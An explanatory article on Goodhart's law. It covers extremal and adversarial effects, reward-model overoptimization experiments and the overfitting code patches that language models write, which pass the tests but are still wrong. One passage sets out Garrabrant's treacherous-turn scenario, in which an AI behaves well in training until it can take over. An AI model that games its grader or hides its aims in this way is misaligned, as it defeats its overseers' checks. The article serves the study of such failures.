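# Extremal and Adversarial Goodhart Effects: Two Ways Strong Optimization Breaks a Proxy, and the Guarantee Each Needs

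## Proxies, optimization pressure and the four Goodhart effects

A proxy is a measure that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and the share of tests that a program passes is a proxy for its correctness. Extremal Goodhart and adversarial Goodhart are two ways a proxy can stop tracking its goal once somebody optimizes for the proxy. Both are named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This observation became known as Goodhart's law.

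The paper appeared in a volume from a conference held in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) credits it with the first reference to the law. It dealt with a new approach to monetary management that the UK authorities adopted in 1971. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the experience of running it as troublesome. Economists at the Bank of England had found a stable relation between the quantity of money, national income and interest rates. The authorities relied on that relation when they removed ceilings on bank lending and planned to control the growth of money through interest rates. In 1972 and 1973 the broad money stock grew far faster than the relation implied. The banks, now free to compete, had begun to offer depositors much better rates, and the relation no longer described how people held their money.

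Later writers have applied the law to almost any measure that disappoints. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) think this may have made it ambiguous. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, they use a narrower definition, under which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relation between the goal and the proxy collapse. This excludes measures that never tracked the goal, which are just bad proxies, and cases where the relation decays for reasons unrelated to optimization.

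### Notation and a running example

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a system by the set S of its possible states. The designer (they say "the regulator") has a goal G, which assigns a number G(s) to every state s. The designer cannot compute G(s), so acts on a proxy M, which also assigns a number to every state. In the simplest form of selection, the designer fixes a threshold c and admits only the states with M(s) ≥ c. Selection can also take other forms, such as making states with high M more probable without excluding any.

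Software repair is one example. Users of the plotting library Matplotlib reported that the tops of some histograms were cut off, because the code computed the axis limits from a thinned-out set of points. Suppose a maintainer asks a language model for a patch. Each possible patch is a state s, and G(s) is the degree to which the patch fixes the fault in every plot a user might draw, without breaking anything else. No one can determine G(s) by reading the code, so the maintainer runs a test suite, and M(s) is the share of the tests that the patch passes. The program that runs the tests and returns this share is the *grader*. With c = 1, the maintainer accepts only patches that pass every test.

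The model writes a different patch each time it gets the request. The *base distribution*, P, gives the probability of each patch before anyone selects among them. The patches the maintainer had seen when deciding that the tests were a good guide to correctness also came from P. In *best-of-N*, the maintainer draws N patches from P and keeps the one with the highest M. N measures the *optimization pressure*, which is how strongly the process favours a high proxy value. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a learned grader to choose among a language model's answers, with N as high as 60,000.

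The *failure set*, F, consists of the states with a high M and an unacceptably low G. Here, these states are what software engineers call overfitting patches, which *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) defines as fixes that pass all the available tests, including the one that reveals the bug, but are still incorrect. *SWE-ABS* (2026) traces such patches to two kinds of gap in a test suite. Either the tests never run the code that the patch affects, or they run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially correct.

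Cases like F occur in practice. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports that grades patches with tests hidden from the model. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier counts on SWE-bench. The first, a manual analysis of 251 patches from one agent, found that 12.75 percent were wrong but passed. The second found that, across three other systems, an average of 7.8 percent of the passing patches were wrong. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used formal verification to look for counterexamples to patches written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, and found them for about a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test. This higher figure does not necessarily mean that newer models write worse patches, because a verifier considers all inputs instead of the few a test author chose.

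Suppose, for illustration, that 2 drafts in 100 are correct and pass every test, 1 in 100 is wrong but passes every test, and the rest fail at least one test. A maintainer who takes the first draft gets a patch from F once in 100 times. With N = 100, at least one draft passes in about 95 cases out of 100. All passing drafts get the same grade, so a third of those cases, about 32, end with a wrong patch. Selection therefore raises the number of correct patches from 2 to 63 in 100, but it also raises the number of wrong patches that pass from 1 to 32. The relation between M and G has not changed, since one passing patch in three is wrong whatever the value of N. Extremal and adversarial Goodhart are more serious because the proportion of passing patches that are wrong increases with optimization pressure.

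### The four effects

In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. His paper with Manheim keeps the four and subdivides some of them.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. Let M = G + X, where X is random error independent of G. A state with a high M will probably have a high G, but it will probably have a high X as well, so G will tend to fall short of what M promised. If G and X both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that the expected value of the goal at a proxy value m is

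E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[G] − E[X]) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)).

When the noise varies as much as the goal does, half of any excess of M over its mean is luck. Test suites often contain a few tests that pass or fail at random, and the patch with the best score has probably been lucky on some of them. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this effect occurs with every inexact measure. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls it the mildest of the four effects because the state with the highest M is still the best choice available. In the formula, the expected goal always rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues saw the goal rise and then fall in their experiments, and inferred that either the noise did not fit the formula's assumptions or some other Goodhart effect was involved.

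*Causal* Goodhart arises when the designer intervenes on the proxy and the goal does not change with it. Projects whose tests all pass tend to have sound code, since careful programmers produce both. A maintainer who deletes the failing tests raises M but leaves the code unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters the marks. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a simple check for the effect: it disappears if one only samples a state with a high M instead of making M high. Choosing among N finished patches alters none of them, so best-of-N with a fixed test suite is free of causal Goodhart.

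The other two effects can make strong optimization harmful even when the designer leaves the proxy alone. In *extremal* Goodhart, selecting for a high M leads to states unlike those in which people observed the relation between M and G, and the relation no longer holds there. In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with a different aim makes high values of M coincide with what it wants instead of with G.

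The extremal and adversarial effects are easy to confuse because the maintainer sees the same thing in both cases, a patch with a perfect score that does not work. Goodhart's original example is also hard to classify. *Goodhart Taxonomy* names the adversarial effect as the primary mechanism behind the original law, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant warn that their categories do not match what the early authors discussed. The warning seems right insofar as the British banks wanted deposits and were not opposed to the Bank of England's equation. The banks had their own aims, but it is disputed whether that makes them adversaries.

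### Average-case and worst-case statements

What would it take to trust the grader? There are two quite different things that a maintainer might want to know about it.

An *average-case* statement is about a particular distribution. For example, if patches come from P, the probability that a patch lies in F is at most ε, written P(F) ≤ ε. Sampling can support such a statement. If the maintainer draws 300 patches from P and experts review every one and find none in F, then P(F) is below 1 percent with about 95 percent confidence. But 300 samples will almost never include a patch that the model writes once in a million drafts, so they don't show what the grader does with one. The bound also holds only for P, and best-of-N delivers patches from a different distribution. In the invented figures given earlier, a failure rate of 1 percent under P became 32 percent after selection. How much the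 bound weakens depends on the density ratio, which is how many times more likely selection makes the bad patches.

A *worst-case* statement is a claim that no patch anyone is allowed to submit lies in F. It involves no distribution over patches, so if it is true, it does not matter who wrote a patch, why they wrote it, or how many others they discarded first. When there are too many possible patches to check one by one, sampling cannot establish the claim, and a proof is needed.

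Ma and colleagues show what such a proof looks like for real software. Their formal specification for the Matplotlib bug requires that, for every list of points, the computed limits enclose all of the points and each of the four limits touches at least one of them. A test tries only a handful of plots, but an implementation proved to meet the specification is correct on every input the specification admits.

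The proof assumes that the existing functions called by the new code have certain stated properties, and that the Python patch is equivalent to the version the verifier checked. The most fundamental condition is that the formal specification captures what people meant by the informal bug report. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can prove this, so they use adversarial checks instead. The specification is therefore also a proxy, though a much tighter one than the tests, and the worst-case guarantee applies to the specification, not to G. When the model had to write its own specifications, only 56 percent passed an audit, and the most common fault was covering only part of the required behaviour. A patch can satisfy such a specification, with a valid proof, and still be in F.

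A worst-case guarantee implies an average-case one for every distribution, but the reverse does not hold. The worst-case guarantee is also harder to obtain, and sometimes impossible, so it matters which one each Goodhart effect requires. The presence of an opponent does not settle this by itself. Adversarial Goodhart seems to need a worst-case guarantee, because rarity does not protect against an opponent who is looking for F. For extremal Goodhart, an average-case bound might be enough if there is also a limit on how far selection can move from P. But best-of-N with N in the millions will also turn up patches that P hardly ever produces, even without an opponent, and an opponent who can submit only ten patches and never learns their scores could well do less damage.

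## How selection alone breaks a proxy

Height is a good proxy for basketball ability, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, would have struggled to play. He reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, wore leg braces to walk, and had little feeling in his legs and feet. *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses him to illustrate extremal Goodhart. People know the relation between height and skill from players of fairly ordinary height. A scout who searched the world for height alone would leave that range, so the proxy can fail even though nobody is trying to fool the scout.

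M tracks G under the base distribution P when E[G | M = m], the average G of the states where M = m, rises with m over the values of M that P commonly produces. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection for high M moves probability to values of M that P rarely produces, and E[G | M = m] levels off or falls there. The definition involves only a distribution, two functions and a selection rule, so it doesn't require a second agent.

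### Two correlated variables in a ball

Garrabrant's mathematical example has no opponent. G and M follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, except that no state lies outside a ball around the average. The ball represents the limits of what is feasible, which need not follow the correlation.

Suppose G and M each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the ball has radius 5, so every possible state satisfies G² + M² ≤ 25. Without the ball, the average G at a given M would be 0.8M, and states would scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 0.6. The line G = 0.8M meets the boundary where 1.64M² = 25, at M ≈ 3.9 and G ≈ 3.1. Past that point, no possible state lies on the line. At M = 4.9, G cannot exceed √(25 − 24.01), or about 1.0, and at M = 5 it must be 0.

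Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this. The ball removes only about 2 in 10,000 points from the full normal distribution, so the overall correlation stays practically 0.8, and M exceeds 3.9 in only about one draw in 80,000.

Now apply best-of-N with a growing N. In the full normal distribution, the winner's M would climb slowly but without end. As *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) recalls, the expected maximum of N standard normal draws never exceeds √(2 log N) and approaches it as N grows, so doubling M takes roughly the fourth power of N. G would follow at 0.8 times M. That shortfall is regressional Goodhart, and the extremal effect would be absent. Inside the ball, the results are different:

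| N | Median M of the winner | Average G at that M |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 million | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 30 trillion | 4.9 | 0.9 |

G peaks when N is around 10,000 and then declines, while M keeps rising. The decline starts slightly before M = 3.9 because the states above the line reach the boundary first. As N grows without limit, the winner approaches the point M = 5, G = 0. The average G of a state picked at random is also 0, so an unlimited search does no better on G than a random pick does on average.

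### An oversimplified model and a change in regime

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two sources of the effect. In the first, which they call *model insufficiency*, a single relation holds everywhere, but the proxy captures only a simplified version of it. Their example is a low-degree polynomial, which fits well where the higher-order terms are small. Suppose the goal is G = x − 0.01x³ for some measurable quantity x, and a designer who has seen only values of x between −1 and 1 adopts the proxy M = x. The proxy is off by at most 0.01 in that range, but G peaks near x = 5.8 and is negative for every x above 10.

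The second source is a *change in regime*, where the relation itself differs between regions. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design speed, so the usual relation between measured speed and damage fails at the top of the scale. Very precise measurements near x = 1 might have revealed the cubic term in the first example, but no number of measurements in moderate winds would show how the gauge behaves in a storm.

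### Why the tail of the error matters

A state can get a high M by having a high G or by having a large error in its favour. Which is more common among the states with the highest M depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse this for M = G + ξ, where the error ξ is at first independent of G. They keep only the fraction q of states with the highest M and compute the correlation between M and G within that fraction as q shrinks. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation goes to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

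Let G be uniform between 0 and 1. A state with goal value g passes a threshold m if its error ξ is at least m − g. Suppose the errors are exponentially distributed, so P(ξ ≥ x) = e^(−λx). Once m is above 1, the state's chance of passing is e^(−λm) · e^(λg). Raising m further reduces this chance by the same factor for every state, so the mix of states that pass doesn't change. Their average G therefore stays the same, which is a weak Goodhart's law.

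When the errors have a heavy tail, large errors become rare only slowly. In a power law, P(ξ ≥ x) is proportional to x^(−k), and in one of their simulations k is 2.5. At a threshold of m = 2, a state with G = 1 needs an error of at least 1 to pass and a state with G = 0 needs at least 2, so the good state is 5.7 times as likely to pass. At m = 10, they need errors of at least 9 and 10, and the good state is only 1.3 times as likely to pass. At m = 100, it is only 2.5 percent more likely to pass. The strong law describes this pattern, in which the average G first climbs as the threshold rises, then falls back toward 0.5, its value without selection.

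Normal errors are much milder. If G and ξ are both normal, the correlation among the top states still tends to zero, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang see no real problem as long as q is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal. For a proxy whose overall correlation with the goal is 0.99, this threshold is about one state in 50 billion. With power-law errors and a bounded goal, trouble starts when q is about as small as ε. A designer using the same proxy can then safely select no more strictly than the top 14 percent, or the top 49 percent if the correlation is 0.9. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

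These last figures assume a goal that cannot exceed 1, so they don't apply to every proxy with heavy-tailed errors. When the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between M and the goal among the top states tends to 1. If the error's tail is much heavier, the correlation eventually turns negative, but this can require very strong selection. In one simulation with ε = 1/256, it happened only when selection kept about one state in four million.

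If the errors are independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy may fail to raise G, but on average it does no worse than picking at random. For any given error, a higher G can only help a state pass the threshold, so the states that pass have an average G at least as high as that of the base distribution.

### Errors that depend on the goal

The floor disappears when the error depends on G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of G, but a thicker tail at lower values. As selection becomes stricter, it favors states with the largest errors, which are increasingly the states with the lowest G, and the average G of the selected states goes to minus infinity. Measuring the mean and variance of the error at each level of G would not reveal the problem.

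El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a more concrete simulation. A platform recommends content to a user and adjusts each recommendation according to whether the user asked for more or less of some quality. G is the user's total satisfaction over 100 rounds. M uses the same formula with one wrong parameter, which understates how far past content shifts the user's taste. Across the candidate algorithms, M and G had a correlation of 0.8, as in the ball example. Among 100,000 candidates, the highest G was about 56,500, but the candidate with the highest M had a G of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that one wrong parameter can be enough for a search to select a candidate that does badly on G.

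Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and classify the outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal itself:

| Outcome | As the threshold on M rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M and G keep a positive correlation, and the average G goes to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but the average G still goes to its maximum |
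| Weak | The average G stays below some bound short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average G goes to its minimum |

"Strong" has a stricter definition here than in the earlier paper. El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify a uniform goal with independent power-law errors as strong because the correlation becomes negative. The new scheme classifies it as only weak because G returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum.

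When the goal and the error are jointly normal, dependence between them changes little. If the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign whatever their covariance. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, G has an exponential distribution, and large errors occur mainly where G is small. The average G falls to zero, its minimum, in proportion to (η/m)^k, where η is the smallest possible error and k is again the exponent of the tail. A larger k means a *lighter* tail, so the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. Large errors are rarer with a lighter tail, but they occur where G is smaller. For example, an error of ten times the minimum typically requires a G of about 1/100 if k = 2, but about 1/1,000 if k = 3. The rule that heavier error tails do more damage therefore holds for independent errors but can fail for dependent ones.

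Light tails don't guarantee safety either. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. It finds that a grader with normally distributed scores can fail under heavy selection if the scores of wrong answers vary a lot. For example, suppose half of all answers are correct, with scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while wrong answers have scores of mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Then 66 percent of the answers that score above 1 are correct, but only 50 percent of those above 3 and 7 percent of those above 5. The grader scores correct answers higher on average, and moderate selection helps, but strong selection gives far worse results than picking an answer at random.

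### Measurements with learned graders

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall in 2022, using models that are now several generations old. To follow G during optimization, they needed its value for a great many answers, which would have been expensive to get from people. Instead, they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, a language model trained to score answers, as G. They used these scores to produce 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the comparisons. The scores of these smaller models served as M. Finally, they optimized the answers of a GPT-3 language model for M, either by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model step by step so that it produces answers with a higher M.

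To express how far the optimized answers had moved from the base distribution, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N. With d as its square root, the gain in G followed

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the grader. The best-of-N curve is a parabola, which peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for N up to 1,000, where d is about 2.4, and then used it to predict the results up to N = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. For large N, d grows like √(log N), just as the maximum of N normal draws does, so the parabola resembles the rise and fall in the ball.

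Larger graders had a smaller b, and more training comparisons also helped, although graders with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. When the language model that wrote the answers had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it gained less from optimization, but G peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the b term. For example, a grader may learn to reward length because longer answers are better throughout its training data, and keep rewarding it where it no longer helps. This explanation of the curves is plausible, but they did not trace the decline to particular features of the answers.

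They did not expect the curves to include any adversarial Goodhart, because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies", and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that are. This limits what the curves can predict about current systems. But the curves are good evidence about selection alone, because the decline appeared with models that, in their judgement, could not have planned it.

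*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the best-of-N part of this design on a larger range of training data, with 8,192 answers per prompt and graders trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest G that optimization reached rose linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but that square root by only 1.4. The paper also plots G for individual prompts and finds clear departures from a normal distribution, especially in the tails. The theory depends on the tails, so formulas that assume normality are least reliable there, and best-of-N selects from the tails when N is large.

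In all these experiments, G is the score of another model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used questions with known answers, so that G is simply whether the answer is correct. Their main interest was a more cautious selection rule, but they also ran ordinary best-of-N for comparison. For each question they drew about 20,000 answers from a small open language model and simulated best-of-N by resampling from them. Four publicly available reward models served as graders, of which OASST was the smallest and ARMO-RM the largest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with N = 8,192 changed the accuracy of the base models by these percentages:

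| Base model | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.61 | +4.10 | +12.12 | +13.12 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.06 | +1.19 | +5.71 | +5.87 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.35 | +11.45 | +27.43 | +30.49 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.10 | +22.46 | +58.31 | +63.69 |

The changes are relative to each model's own accuracy, and the reported errors are between 1 and 2 points. With OASST, accuracy first rose with N and later fell, while the grader's scores kept rising. With ARMO-RM, the same search over answers from the same models produced large gains. So a large N does not cause extremal Goodhart by itself. The grader must also give its highest scores to too many wrong answers.

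Independent errors cannot push accuracy below the base model's, so the negative column implies that, for at least some questions, OASST's errors must depend on whether the answer is correct and must favour wrong answers at high scores. Huang and colleagues examined the scores for one GSM8K question in detail. Under ARMO-RM, the top score among wrong answers was lower than the top score among correct ones, so a large enough N would always select a correct answer. One question is weak evidence about the whole set, but the pattern is what the contest between tails predicts.

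Results on the other two benchmarks are noisier. On MATH, a set of harder problems, OASST lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 20 percent, with an error of 8 points, and left Phi-3-Mini's roughly unchanged. On the college mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, its effects ranged from −5.6 to +16.8 percent, with errors of 5 to 10 points, so those results are inconclusive.

### Whether anyone can locate the peak in advance

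If G rises and then falls, a designer would like to stop optimizing at the peak. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate that point beforehand without a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimization.

For best-of-N with a fixed grader, this seems too pessimistic. Rank all states by M, let u run from 0 for the lowest rank to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average G of the states at rank u. The average G of the winner is then

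V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

Each increase in N shifts weight towards the higher ranks. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) also has a single peak. Once an extra draw fails to raise the average, no later draw will, so a designer who can measure G on a sample of states can increase N until the average stops rising. The proof does not cover a Q with several peaks, which can result from averaging over easy prompts that peak early and hard ones that peak late. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations for a log-normal error suggest another exception, in which G rises, falls and then rises again, though they have doubts about the numerical accuracy.

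*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* goes further by using only the proxy scores, not G, to estimate the risk of drawing too many samples. However, its stopping method is meant for graders whose scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, and the paper does not establish what happens when wrong answers score higher on average. This is a serious restriction, because a designer who already knows that the scores separate the two has less reason to worry about drawing too many samples.

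Maier and colleagues' claim is better supported when the search is very strong. In the ball, Q rises over 99.993 percent of the ranks and falls over the rest. To observe the fall directly, a designer would have to measure G for more than ten thousand random states, about as many as the N at which the trouble begins. A designer who can measure only 300 has to extrapolate, as Gao and colleagues did from 1,000 to 60,000. Their extrapolation worked, but it would have failed if the regime had changed between those two values.

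### Errors that exist before the search

In the formula for V(N), the curve Q does not depend on N, because M and G are fixed functions of the state and P is fixed too. Every error the search finds therefore exists before the first draw, and the search only changes which errors affect the result. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes this failure: a learned grader may be accurate on the typical outputs of the base model but inaccurate on the typical outputs of best-of-N, and a larger N makes it more likely that the chosen output is one on which proxy and goal disagree.

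So a winner is, on average, as good as any other state with the same score. In the ball, a state with M = 4.2 has an average G of 2.4 whether it was the first draw or the best of a million. Reinforcement learning is more complicated because it changes the distribution of outputs during training and can reach states that P would almost never produce. But if the grader is fixed, its errors at those states existed before training began, though an agent that exploits its scorer is harder to classify.

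Attempts to remove the errors also do not cause new ones. Suppose the maintainer of the plotting library finds that some faulty patches pass because no test uses an empty list of points, and adds such a test. Those patches now fail. As long as nobody retrains the model on the results, the model still writes every other kind of faulty patch exactly as often as before, because its drafts do not depend on the tests.

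## How an agent breaks a proxy by steering toward its errors

Suppose the maintainer publishes the test suite and pays a contractor for every patch that passes. Once the maintainer adds a test with an empty list of points, the contractor will respond by handling empty lists, and will have a reason to look for whatever else the tests miss. Which faulty patches reach the maintainer now depends on what the tests check.

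*Goodhart Taxonomy* traces adversarial Goodhart to the incentive that optimizing a proxy M for a goal G gives other agents to correlate their own goals with M, which destroys the correlation between M and G. Let G_A be such an agent's goal, which, like G, assigns a number to every state. Garrabrant argues that G and G_A are naturally opposed because both depend on the same resources, so states that the agent makes high in G_A will tend not to be high in G.

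His simplest example is an aspiring basketball player who lies about his height. The shared resource is a place on the team, which the scout wants to give to the best player and the liar wants for himself. Height failed as a proxy for Robert Wadlow's basketball ability only because he was taller than anyone else on record, but a player who is 6 feet 3 and claims to be 6 feet 7 breaks the proxy at heights that scouts see often.

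Garrabrant also applies the idea to an AI system that makes a *treacherous turn*, behaving well only while it is too weak to take over. Here G is doing what people want forever, M is doing what they want in training, and G_A is whatever the system wants to do with the universe. Good behaviour in training serves almost any G_A if it leads to power later, so M and G can agree in every observed case. He sees the same structure in the *universal prior*, an idealized prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. If one of those hypotheses amounts to a simulated agent, that agent could supply accurate predictions until people relied on them, then use later predictions to manipulate the world.

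Garrabrant writes that avoiding adversarial Goodhart is very difficult in theory and that people understand very little about how to do it. He suggests keeping the proxy secret or making it very simple, but has little confidence in either. *Goodhart Taxonomy* also notes that an adversary can use extremal Goodhart, because manipulating a few states with extreme proxy values is easier than manipulating all states. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Garrabrant add that an adversary does not want to start manipulating until the tests are over, so the designer may learn nothing about it from more tests of the same kind.

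### Campbell's law as a model

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart by the designer's role. In *adversarial misalignment*, the designer does not know about an agent's goal or is not wary enough of it, and the agent selects among the states knowing that the designer will later select by M. In a *cobra effect*, the designer uses incentives to enlist the agent.

The line between adversarial misalignment and a cobra effect is not always sharp. A reader commenting on *new paper expanding on the goodhart taxonomy*, an online announcement of Manheim and Garrabrant's work, described a grant-maker who wants practical applications and favours proposals that promise them. Theorists write about applications in their proposals and then do the theory they wanted to do anyway. The reader called this adversarial misalignment, which fits to the extent that the money does not change what the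 theorists want. But the grant also rewards a high M, so the case could equally be a cobra effect.

Manheim and Garrabrant's main model of misalignment is named after Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that heavy use of a social indicator exposes it to "corruption pressures". The designer's proxy is M = G + X, where X is an error. The agent sees this proxy and adopts its own metric, M_A = G_A · X.

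To see why an agent would want such an odd metric, imagine a firm that supplies patches and also sells a cloud service. G_A is how heavily a patch relies on the service, and X is how far the patch's test score overstates its quality. Assume G, G_A and X are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, so a negative value means below average.

The firm first screens its drafts and keeps those with a high G_A · X. The product is high when both factors are high or when both are very negative, since −2 times −2 is 4. So the firm keeps patches that rely on its service and get flattering scores, and patches that avoid the service and get unflattering ones. The maintainer then selects for a high M, which favours a high X. This removes the patches with unflattering scores, and most of the remaining patches rely on the service.

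Even weak screening is enough. Suppose the firm discards only the half of its drafts in which G_A and X have opposite signs. The average G_A of the remaining drafts is still 0, but the maintainer raises it by selecting on M. If the maintainer accepts the fraction q with the highest M, the average G_A of the accepted patches is about 0.80 · (1 − q), which is 0.40 for the top half and 0.79 for the top 1 percent.

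| Drafts that the firm keeps | Correlation of M with G | Correlation of M with G_A |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.71 | 0 |
| The half in which G_A and X have the same sign | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| The tenth with the highest G_A · X | 0.55 | 0.67 |

After the strictest screening, M is a better proxy for the firm's goal than for the maintainer's. This is partly because a high product requires large positive or negative values of X, so the errors in M become larger.

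Screening by sign alone leaves M as good a guide to G as before. It also leaves the distribution of each variable unchanged, so a maintainer who sampled drafts at random and compared scores with quality, or counted how many relied on the service, would see no change. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, this is not yet a Goodhart effect, because the relation between M and G has not collapsed. It harms the maintainer only if reliance on the service is itself bad. But then G should reflect that, and G and G_A would be opposed, as Garrabrant assumes, rather than independent as they are here.

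The firm could gain more by keeping the drafts with a high G_A. If it kept the half with the highest G_A, the average would be 0.80 even if the maintainer chose at random. However, a random sample would reveal the change. The product is less profitable but much harder to detect.

Manheim and Garrabrant make a further claim about the model that needs a correction. They let X be normal with mean μ and variance σ², and state that the agent's goal and its metric have zero correlation over all states, then a positive one among the states that the designer selects. If G_A is independent of X, the covariance of G_A and G_A · X is μ times the variance of G_A. With G_A at mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of the product is μ² + σ², so the correlation is

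μ / √(μ² + σ²).

This is zero only if μ = 0. With μ and σ both equal to 1, it is already 0.71 before anyone selects anything.

The rest of the claim is correct. Suppose μ = 0 at first, and the designer's selection leaves X with mean 1.5 and variance 0.3, with G_A unchanged and still independent of X. The correlation between M_A and G_A then rises from 0 to 1.5/√2.55, or about 0.94. X is almost always positive in the selected region, so choosing a high G_A · X there is nearly the same as choosing a high G_A. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the model and calls the agent's metric "purely parasitic", because it is of no use to the agent unless the victim acts. That description also requires μ = 0, because when a proxy scores states too high on average (μ > 0), M_A is a usable proxy for G_A from the start.

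### Cobra effects

The name comes from a story about colonial India, which may not be true. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras and killed them to collect it, and there ended up being more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant represent the reward by changing the agent's goal from G_A to G_A + M, so the agent keeps its old aims but also wants a high value of the proxy M.

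In a *normal* cobra effect, the agent raises M through a cause that was constant or hidden when the designer studied the system. Before the reward, nobody had a reason to breed cobras, so a dead cobra meant one fewer in the wild. A software company that pays its programmers for each bug they fix runs the same risk, because the programmers can add bugs and then fix them. This is causal Goodhart, except that the agent rather than the designer intervenes on the proxy.

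In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the designer offers the same kind of incentive, but the agent only selects. For example, a contractor paid for each passing patch could have a language model write 1,000 drafts, run the public tests on all of them and submit one that passes. The contractor changes neither the tests nor how the drafts are generated. This is best-of-N, with whatever regressional and extremal effects it brings, but the maintainer sees a single patch and does not know that N was 1,000.

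### Failures among several agents

Manheim soon called these subcases incomplete and too focused on an agent facing a regulator, in *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, a draft he posted for comment. His follow-up paper, *Multiparty Dynamics*, defines a more general multi-agent failure, in which an agent that could have done well behaves in a way that hurts its own outcome because of what other agents do. The definition neither requires nor excludes malice.

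Manheim's practical example of manipulation is an electricity market. Some grids use a program with known criteria to set prices and decide how much each producer supplies. A company that owns power plants or lines can predict how the program will respond when a plant is offline, so it can schedule maintenance to push prices in its favour. Manheim cites the American energy company Enron as a case and describes the manipulation as legal.

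The paper distinguishes five kinds of failure:

| Failure | What happens | One of Manheim's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several agents together change the system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate | Fishing fleets in different regions each watch their local stock, and the whole population collapses |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Scientists spend effort on competing for grants that they could have spent on research |
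| Adversarial optimization | An opponent uses its knowledge of the victim to pick cases that the victim misjudges | A chess engine chooses the openings in which its opponent is weakest |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent invents or hides evidence that the victim relies on | Someone posts false reviews, or discourages dissatisfied customers from writing any |
| Goal co-option | An opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on | An attacker changes the labels in a victim's training data |

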